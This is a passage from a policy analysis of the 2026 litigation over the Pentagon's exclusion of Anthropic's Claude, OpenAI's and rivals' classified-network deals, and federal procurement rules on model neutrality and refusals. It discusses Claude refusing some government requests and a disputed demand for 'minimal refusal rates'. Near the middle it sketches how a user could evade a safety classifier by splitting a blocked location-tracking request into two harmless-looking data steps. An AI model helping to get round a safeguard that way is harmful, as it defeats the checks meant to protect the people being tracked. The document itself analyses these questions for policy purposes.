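The talks are much stronger evidence against the claim that officials feared sabotage, and so are the government's later discussions with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model. The National Security Agency began to deploy Mythos, according to press reports Lin cites.

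Lin also held that the company was entitled to notice and a chance to answer before the ban. Anthropic could have used that chance to correct the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off. She relied partly on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm that the government had listed as a Chinese military company.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but Lin found that the company was entitled to a permanent injunction against the measures. The department and other agencies can still stop buying Claude by lawful means.

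### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic therefore had to fight the second designation separately. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

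On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that they did not matter.

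Katsas also thought the department had good reason to worry. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what Claude would do. He concluded that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

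The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. They thought terminating the contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. On free speech, they attributed the department's action to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, since the department had done business with the company through years of public advocacy. They accepted notice after the fact because the matter was urgent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

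Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. She thought that "otherwise manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should therefore cover only deceptive and subversive acts. On a broader reading, she warned, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department dislikes becomes a certain security risk rather than a possible one.

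The wording partly supports each side. "Maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not intend to require malice for the others. But if any control over a product's operation counts as manipulation, the mention of sabotage adds almost nothing. Henderson's reading also fits better with the legislative history, which she describes as concerned with hostile actors rather than suppliers with unwelcome terms.

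The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that the company could not enforce it by technical means. Katsas called Anthropic "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be partly right, since Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model but decides how to train the next one. The seriousness of the remaining risk depends on the quality of the department's own tests, and Lin found that the government had presented no evidence that they would fail.

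### How both rulings stand

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No causal connection with speech |
| Notice | Required before the ban | Sufficient afterwards |
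| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force; petition for rehearing pending |

The rulings are compatible on the statutes. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but held that section 4713 does not require one. Their constitutional conclusions are much harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same few weeks of events. Neither court has to follow the other, and their conclusions differ partly because Lin was also ruling on the two social media orders, which were far broader than the formal designation and contained the insults.

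The department needs only one valid designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the section 4713 order as binding despite the California injunction. The order applies to them through clauses in their contracts, and they may have to search for Anthropic products in their government work, report them, and stop using them if the department says so.

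The ban's standard clause forbids contractors from providing or using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract", so a defence supplier can still use it on work for an unrelated commercial customer. Hegseth tried to go much further and forbid all business with Anthropic, but the government conceded that no statute authorised this, and Lin ruled it unlawful.

Many cases between these are unclear. For example, a contractor's accounting software may run on Claude and support its defence contracts only indirectly, and the lawyers are not sure whether the clause covers it. Some contractors may find it simpler to drop Anthropic altogether, which would partly recreate the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

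The injunction stops civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but any of them can still choose another model for its own lawful reasons.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists Anthropic's four arguments: that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice and response protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

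The government responded on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of the statute, which would apply to any supplier that controls how its product works. The government's claim is more plausible if it means that few suppliers will ever refuse a term the department considers essential.

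The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider such petitions unlikely to succeed but think this one has better odds than most, given the dissent and the conflict with California. The designation remains in force until the court acts.

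### Can a developer keep a safety restriction?

Before 2026, a developer that refused a term mainly risked losing the sale. It can still refuse, but since the D.C. Circuit's ruling it also risks having the department remove its model from other companies' defence contracts. The department had committed only about $2 million under Anthropic's prototype agreement, while the company estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars. An agency with almost no leverage over a developer through funding can therefore have a great deal through its power to exclude the developer's model from defence contracts.

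The ruling also makes it riskier for developers to build restrictions into their models. Tillipman thinks use restrictions depend on such technical controls, but the majority treated Anthropic's use of training to enforce its limits as the reason it posed a risk. A developer that trains its model to refuse gives the department grounds to exclude it, but one that relies on the contract alone may be unable to detect a breach. The majority's reasoning is not obviously limited to surveillance and weapons. A developer that trains its model to refuse help with a dangerous pathogen is also building in a restriction, although the department would have less reason to object to it.

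Former officials have asked the full court to intervene. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and others with national security experience believe the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI. If they are right, a rule that discourages developers from building safeguards would leave the armed forces worse off. Developers might also keep quiet about their models' weaknesses. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a competitor that reached the same conclusion about its own model now has a reason to disclose less.

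The Pentagon's supporters reply that they accept safeguards but think the government should set them, and that a company that disagrees can stay out of military work. After the ruling, Michael wrote that troops would sleep better knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. This argument is strongest where the law already protects the people at risk. It is weaker where the law has fallen behind the technology, as Anthropic said it had on surveillance. Leaving safeguards to the government also does little to help an agency learn about a defect that only the developer has noticed.

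The limits on weapons and surveillance might need different solutions. For weapons, the parties could have agreed that Claude would not control one until it passed a test run by the department. That would have left the final decision with the military while using the developer's knowledge. No test could settle whether the government should use AI to watch Americans on a large scale, but Congress could settle that by changing the law. The new limit would then apply to every contract with an "any lawful use" clause.

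## OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI signed an agreement that lets the Defense Department use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says the agreement also protects the two limits that Anthropic had refused to give up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted Emil Michael one day after the department gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and they had a framework within 24 hours, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. OpenAI disclosed several clauses on 28 February. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

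Altman went back to Michael for stronger wording on surveillance after employees and customers objected, and OpenAI announced the new wording on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it. Altman conceded that the original deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

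As Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, it is puzzling that the department accepted from OpenAI what it had just rejected from Anthropic. Tillipman has a convincing explanation. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined similar limits by reference to existing law and department policy, which the department interprets. On this account, the department cared mainly about who decides how the limits apply. A Pentagon official told Axios that the March wording showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

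OpenAI did not disclose the legal form of the deal, and in March Tillipman could not determine it. Papers The Intercept later obtained indicate that the deal is an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype OT. The Contract Disputes Act therefore does not apply, and any procedure for settling disagreements is in text the public has not seen.

### The terms one by one

If the government breaks the terms, the only contractual remedy OpenAI names is to terminate the agreement. The table shows how far that remedy depends on someone noticing the breach, and which terms OpenAI can enforce without terminating the agreement.

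| Term | Who interprets it | Who could see a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lawful purposes | The department's lawyers | The department; OpenAI sees requests but perhaps not their purpose | Termination, after the event |
| Existing weapons and surveillance rules | The department, unless a case reaches court | Mostly the department | Termination; legal action if someone has standing to sue |
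| No intentional domestic surveillance | The department, which knows its own intentions | Mostly the department | Termination, if OpenAI can show intent |
| No use by intelligence agencies | Both parties | OpenAI, if it controls the accounts | OpenAI can refuse access |
| Cloud-only deployment | Leaves little to interpret | Both parties | OpenAI can decline to hand over a copy |
| OpenAI's safety software | OpenAI | OpenAI; users see what it blocks | An immediate block |
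| Cleared OpenAI staff | Both parties | The staff, where they work | They can object or have the software changed |

Even the Pentagon may have less information than the table suggests. The Brennan Center questions whether the department can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary AI systems.

The published clause on autonomous weapons is narrower than OpenAI's summary, which describes a complete ban. The clause bars the department from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. It also cites a 2023 department directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons before deployment. This is a safety requirement, but the department would have to follow the directive even without OpenAI's contract.

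A new Secretary could rewrite that directive. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models would remain under the old standard. However, the published clauses give a date only for the weapons directive, not for the department's policy in general. An unpublished clause may specify that the current versions of the other laws and policies continue to apply.

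The original surveillance clause has a similar weakness. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as measured by the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other existing legal authorities. These all predate Edward Snowden's revelations and did not stop the government from collecting millions of Americans' phone records, as Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* observes. They also bind the government whether or not a contract mentions them, so the clause mainly adds a right for OpenAI to leave the agreement.

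The original clause covered only "private information", which, according to Axios, would have left out location, browsing and financial records that the department buys from data brokers. The March wording clearly improves on this in one respect, because it also prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are the problem. Laperruque explains that when agencies buy data in bulk under Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection, they expect to get some Americans' records but call this incidental. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have had location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

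The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, so searching data it already holds does not count. Much of the work a language model could do for an analyst is searching and sorting. The new clause mentions "use" of commercial data, which suggests a broader meaning, but a department lawyer could argue that it still prohibits only tracking, surveillance or monitoring. The executive branch has never published its legal reasons for believing that buying commercial data satisfies the Fourth Amendment, so OpenAI may have to judge whether a use is lawful without knowing them.

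Tillipman suggests that the parties close the gap by either defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or agreeing on a procedure for when such results appear. For instance, the system could hold back any answer that names an American until a reviewer has checked it. A reviewer could apply that rule without guessing what the user intended.

OpenAI says the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the services. The contract language that OpenAI quoted does not include this affirmation. OpenAI's announcement says that serving those agencies would require a new agreement, but Altman wrote of a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, according to Axios. The difference matters because the department can amend an other transaction (OT) agreement without another competition.

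It is also unclear which intelligence work the contract excludes. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told a colleague that the contract does not cover the intelligence community's work under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which generally governs covert intelligence gathering. Fortune (2026) notes that only some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work comes under Title 50, so excluding Title 50 work would still let the contract cover the rest. Laperruque reads the March announcement as excluding intelligence agencies themselves, which would rule out all of the agency's work.

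U.S. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so its existing training contract with OpenAI does not contradict the exclusion of such agencies. But Poulson points out that Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once ran Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Two organisations this closely connected could easily pass work to each other. Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another military office run a request on its behalf, and how access would work in a joint task force. OpenAI controls who logs in, but it may not know whom a user is making a request for.

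Under the agreement, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is probably the easiest term to verify, because it depends only on whether the department has a copy of the model.

Keeping the model off the drone does much less to limit its use in weapons that a person formally controls. A model in the cloud can still propose targets for an officer to approve, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system as a warning. Its users spent less than a minute on each target it generated, and one described his role as nothing more than a "stamp of approval".

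OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software around a model that limits what users can do with it. The stack includes classifiers, separate programs that check for prohibited uses, and OpenAI can update them while the department is using the model. OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training.

OpenAI claims that all this gives its agreement more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi disputes this, citing public and private sources that Anthropic's Claude Gov also had trained refusals, external classifiers and engineers who could monitor queries. That account is hard to reconcile with the facts Judge Lin treated as undisputed, which were that Anthropic could neither see nor block the Pentagon's use of the model. If she was right, OpenAI has more control than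 Anthropic had.

The department's choice of supplier is rather odd. Michael had feared that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour during an operation, which Anthropic could not do, but OpenAI says it can change what its classifiers block at any time.

The cleared staff are engineers who help the government use the system, with safety researchers also "in the loop". The February amendment allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. They might notice misuse there that no classifier would detect. But their job is to make the system useful to the people whose misuse they would be reporting, and secrecy rules could limit whom they tell. According to Tillipman, Altman has told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions".

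### Contract wording or technical controls

Tillipman mainly objects to leaving such questions to contracts at all. The government interprets the law first, and during an operation it may be the only party to do so. The developer can object only later. It may also be unable to withdraw its model. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

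She also objects to how the terms came about. OpenAI and the department rewrote a limit on surveillance within days because of a public backlash, and Altman announced the change on social media. They could narrow the limit just as quickly, perhaps without an announcement. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, and Congress would have to debate it in public. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the revised terms, similarly wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

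OpenAI replies that its software and staff add protection beyond the wording and make its limits more enforceable. It criticises developers that rely mainly on usage policies. Tillipman partly agrees with OpenAI, and thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on offer because it can stop a use before it happens.

In a hypothetical case, someone has been flying drones over a military base near the border, and an officer has phone location data that the department bought from a broker. The officer asks OpenAI's model to list every phone that was within a mile of the base on the nights of the flights and trace where each one went. Most of the phones belong to Americans. Suppose the search is lawful because its purpose is to find a foreign operator, but OpenAI's classifier misclassifies it as mass tracking and blocks it.

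The contract alone could not have prevented the search. The officer would have had the list within minutes, and the department would have said that it was not deliberately monitoring Americans. OpenAI might have disagreed and terminated the agreement months later, but the department would still have the list. On this point, OpenAI is right that software protects people better than contract wording.

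But OpenAI has blocked a lawful use under a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", and the published text does not settle which term prevails. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memorandum indicates the department's answer, because in it he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". If OpenAI keeps the block, it exercises the kind of veto Hegseth objected to, and somebody may die if the next drone carries explosives. OpenAI would also risk exclusion, because the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" could presumably cover a classifier as well as training. If OpenAI lifts the block after a complaint, the protection depends on how much pressure it is willing to resist.

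Such conflicts could be routine. Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is prohibited, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 90 prohibited ones and about 1,000 lawful ones. Any system that screens for something rare has this problem. Users would mostly experience the software as an obstacle and ask for a looser setting. Altman seems to expect this. He told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

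The officer could also get around the block by asking the model to match two lists of device numbers and then sort the results by time. Each request looks like ordinary data handling, so a classifier that checked them separately might allow both.

A law could decide whether the military may trace Americans' phones in this way, perhaps by requiring a warrant or making an exception for threats to a base. OpenAI could then set its classifier to match the law, and would no longer be substituting its judgement for that of elected officials. But the law alone would not have stopped the officer any faster than the contract would. Tillipman's argument is stronger on who should choose the limits than on why the military should do without the software once they are chosen.

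### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A few weeks earlier, the department wanted OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates," according to a disputed document, the version of amendment P00003 released to The Intercept. The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this text was the signed contract, then retracted the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, later suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the release. He promised a full account but stopped answering. The lawyer later promised the "correct document" but gave no definite date. No report of its release had appeared by late November 2026.

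OpenAI's denial is broader than the department's. OpenAI says it "never agreed" to such language, while the department says only that the phrase is not in any "active" contract, which could be true even if an earlier version contained it. The amendment of 27 February cannot settle the matter, because the government redacted the part about testing the models. The "System Oversight" section, which might specify who can override a block, is entirely redacted.

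If OpenAI had accepted the disputed text, its model could still have had safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse very little and still run classifiers around it. OpenAI would then have depended more on the classifiers and on its discretion to configure them.

### What rival developers agreed to

Google gave up some of that discretion. In late April 2026, it amended its contract to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

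Google's limits cover the same dangers in softer language. PYMNTS quotes the parties as agreeing that Gemini is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the department should not use it for either. It isn't clear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, the agreement might allow mass surveillance under human supervision. The mention of "target selection" goes further than anything in OpenAI's published clauses, but according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

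Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to the consensus that neither use is acceptable without appropriate human oversight. In February, it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A developer can still refuse a project, even if it has given up its say in how the military uses a model it has already supplied.

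Less is known about xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that it accepted "any lawful purpose" on classified networks before Google did. Altman told his employees that he assumed xAI would offer to do whatever the department wanted, but he was guessing about a competitor.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies for classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. DW notes that Anthropic was left out. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists Oracle as an eighth company and reports that the agreements are for "lawful operational use". The article presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the Google deal suggests that the terms vary. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft,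 AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations.

Open models weaken the case for relying on the developer's software, because the department can run them on its own computers and choose which classifiers to use, if any. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, also wants to avoid depending on a single vendor. This is sensible protection against an outage or a price rise, but it means an officer whose request OpenAI blocked could try Gemini next, and the department could ask Google to adjust the filter if Gemini blocked it too.

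Only a rule that covers every supplier would prevent this, and at the end of April Congress was far from passing one, according to Axios. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the department awards a contract, and to adopt a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before they approve an AI weapon's action. A five-second minimum would still have allowed users of Lavender to spend less than a minute on each target.

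## Purchase clauses that govern how a model behaves

The Pentagon's agreements for classified networks deal mainly with what the military may do with a model. Agencies are also starting to use ordinary purchase contracts to regulate a model's answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. OMB, the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025.

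### Two principles and four documents

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This wording might allow a slant that the developer openly discloses.

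OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things whenever they seek bids for an LLM:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
- guides that help staff use the model properly;
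- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, such as the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable.

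Large developers already produce most of the basic documents, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. It also tells the agency little beyond what the developer chooses to report. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies must include terms on the two principles in new purchases. They "should, to the extent practicable" add the terms to existing contracts before exercising an option to extend them, while the agency still has some leverage. But an official who finds this impracticable can apparently extend the contract without the terms.

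Many agencies buy models through resellers or integrators, which may know little about how the developer trained the models. Vought accepts that what an agency can learn or get changed will then depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate. He tells agencies to take this into account but does not exempt resellers. A reseller that adds its own filters or instructions may have to disclose them.

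The rules do not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military operations, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them for these systems where practicable. They also do not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### What higher-stakes uses require

M-26-04 complements M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI. The White House (2025) released it together with M-25-21, which covers using AI, and blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for agencies' slow adoption. M-25-21 requires agencies to have risk management practices for "high-impact" uses, according to *Memo 25-21* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy. In these uses, the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights,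 safety or access to essential services.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, shows how one agency combines these rules. The office that wants the system first assesses its likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights, and decides what bias testing and human oversight it needs. For a high-impact system, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing before award, and lawyers and cybersecurity officials must review it. Any covered AI system must be tested for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before staff use it, and monitored afterwards.

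The neutrality terms apply whatever an agency plans to use an LLM for, while the strictest reviews apply only to some uses. A chatbot that drafts newsletters needs the neutrality terms but probably not the chief AI officer's agreement. One that recommends whether to cut off someone's benefits would need both. Both sets of rules mainly concern the agency's own use, so following them wouldn't necessarily reveal whether the same model could help a member of the public make a weapon.

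The Energy Department's standard clause does require the contractor to disclose some information about wider safety. The contractor must give advance notice of changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the model's answers. On request, it must also describe its red-teaming and its monitoring after deployment. An agency could use the same kind of clause to require a test for dangerous capabilities.

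### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department issued its own version on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on a report by DefenseScoop, describes three attachments. The first is a memorandum in which the buying office chooses which disclosures to require. The second has standard wording for requests for bids, and the third has wording for the contract.

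If the department sends written notice that a model's answer appears to violate the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to reply, according to MeriTalk, though correcting the model may take longer. The templates treat compliance as a material term, which gives the department grounds to act if a contractor refuses to correct a violation.

The department's purchasing chief, John Tenaglia, made compliance mandatory but allowed each component to tailor the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase. This makes sense for a department that buys both transcription software and intelligence tools. But the Navy could demand a developer's bias test results while the Army accepts a standard model card for the same product. The Army would then know little about what the Navy had learned unless the Navy shared it.

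The templates may not cover the most disputed military uses of AI. OMB exempts national security systems, which probably include the classified networks covered by OpenAI's and Google's agreements. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's guidance extends the principles to these systems, or whether OMB's rules apply to prototype OTs, since these are not procurement contracts.

### A draft ban on refusals

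In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a much more demanding clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which other agencies order. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

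GSA added that a vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the ban would therefore have applied mainly to the filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is in use. For example, if a health official asked how a toxin could spread through a ventilation system and the developer's filter blocked the question because of company policy rather than a legal requirement, the vendor would have had to allow the answer. If the model itself refused because of its training, the vendor would not have had to change it.

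A developer that wanted to keep a restriction would therefore have had a reason to train it into the model. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts partly because the company could enforce its restrictions through training. Together, the two approaches would leave a developer no safe technical means of enforcing a limit the government rejects.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It applies only when an LLM processes government data, and it exempts models that are incidental to a purchase or embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. The government's licence now covers only the work described in the contract.

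Lawyers disagree about whether the revised clause keeps the ban on refusals. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) both report that GSA removed it. But Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that remain largely unchanged. Because three firms that specialise in such contracts disagree, GSA should probably state its intention plainly in the final clause.

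The June draft is stricter on neutrality. The March version required a contractor to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, while the June draft requires it to ensure that they are followed. GSA also dropped "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma. That example had made the clause easier to attack as partisan because it named only one side's ideas.

Both drafts would let the government test the deployed system at any time with its own questions, without showing them to the vendor. This would narrow the information gap more than any other term in the clause, because the agency would not have to rely on the developer's account or on questions the developer had already seen. Under the June draft, GSA would have to disclose information about a test if it used the result to act against a contractor. That seems fair to the contractor, but the agency would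 then need new questions for the next test.

The June draft also requires 30 days' notice of a planned material change, such as replacing a model. If a contractor finds that a change has weakened safety guardrails or made answers less truthful, it must report this within seven days.

"Eyes off" rules could also make misuse harder to detect. They would require automated processing that keeps the vendor's staff from reading government data. This would protect citizens' records and official secrets, but it would also stop a developer's safety team from reading a suspicious conversation. An automated filter could still block the conversation if the contract allows such filters.

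### Comments from contractors, and where the clause stands

Contractors' strongest objection is that the clause holds them responsible for models they do not control. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality or make the developer reveal how it works. The Coalition wants contractors to be protected from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate, and to be required only to make commercially reasonable efforts to obtain information.

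GSA's June draft partly answers this objection by dividing suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own duties. A contractor can either pass on the relevant duties or obtain a statement from the supplier that it has met them. Neither option helps much if the supplier will not sign anything. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, calls the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model.

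If GSA excused contractors whenever a developer refused to answer, as the Coalition wants, contractors would have less reason to choose developers that do answer. GSA could instead excuse contractors only if they disclosed the refusal before the contract was awarded, so that the agency could compare them with bidders whose developers were more open.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) warned that the March draft could limit competition and raise the government's costs. PSC welcomed some of the June revisions but fears that the remaining paperwork will burden some companies disproportionately.

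The comment period closed on 3 August. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) described the draft as a way to gather views before further action, which could be a formal rule or a deviation from the agency's existing regulations. GSA appears not to have issued a final clause by late November 2026, so agencies still had to write their own terms under M-26-04, as the Energy Department had done.

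### What happens when an agency disputes an answer

Suppose an Energy Department analyst uses a chatbot bought through a reseller. She asks whether a carbon tax would hurt poor households. The chatbot answers yes without mentioning that the effect depends heavily on how the government uses the revenue. She reports the answer as biased.

The department's clause prohibits a model from systematically favouring a viewpoint by default, so one biased answer probably would not prove a breach. The department writes 200 pairs of questions that differ only in which side's policy they mention. Reviewers who do not know the purpose of the test judge which policy is treated more harshly. They see a difference in 100 pairs, and the same side is treated more harshly in 65 of those. If the model favoured neither side, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than one in 250 such tests.

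The contracting officer sends a written notice and sets a deadline for correction. The reseller must then submit and carry out a plan at no extra cost to the government. If the reseller fails to do so, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend the function or record the failure in the reseller's performance evaluation. Under the Pentagon's templates, the reseller would have had 15 business days to respond to the notice.

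| What the department wants to know | What it can check | What it may be unable to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot give this answer? | Its own logs | Whether the developer has since changed the model |
| Is there a consistent tilt? | The paired questions | Whether the tilt is bias or follows the evidence |
| What caused it? | The reseller's own instructions and filters, if disclosed | Whether the cause lies in the developer's training |
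| Did anyone intend it? | Written instructions that favour one side | Decisions made inside the developer |
| Did the correction work? | New questions that the reseller has not seen | How the model behaves on topics nobody tested |

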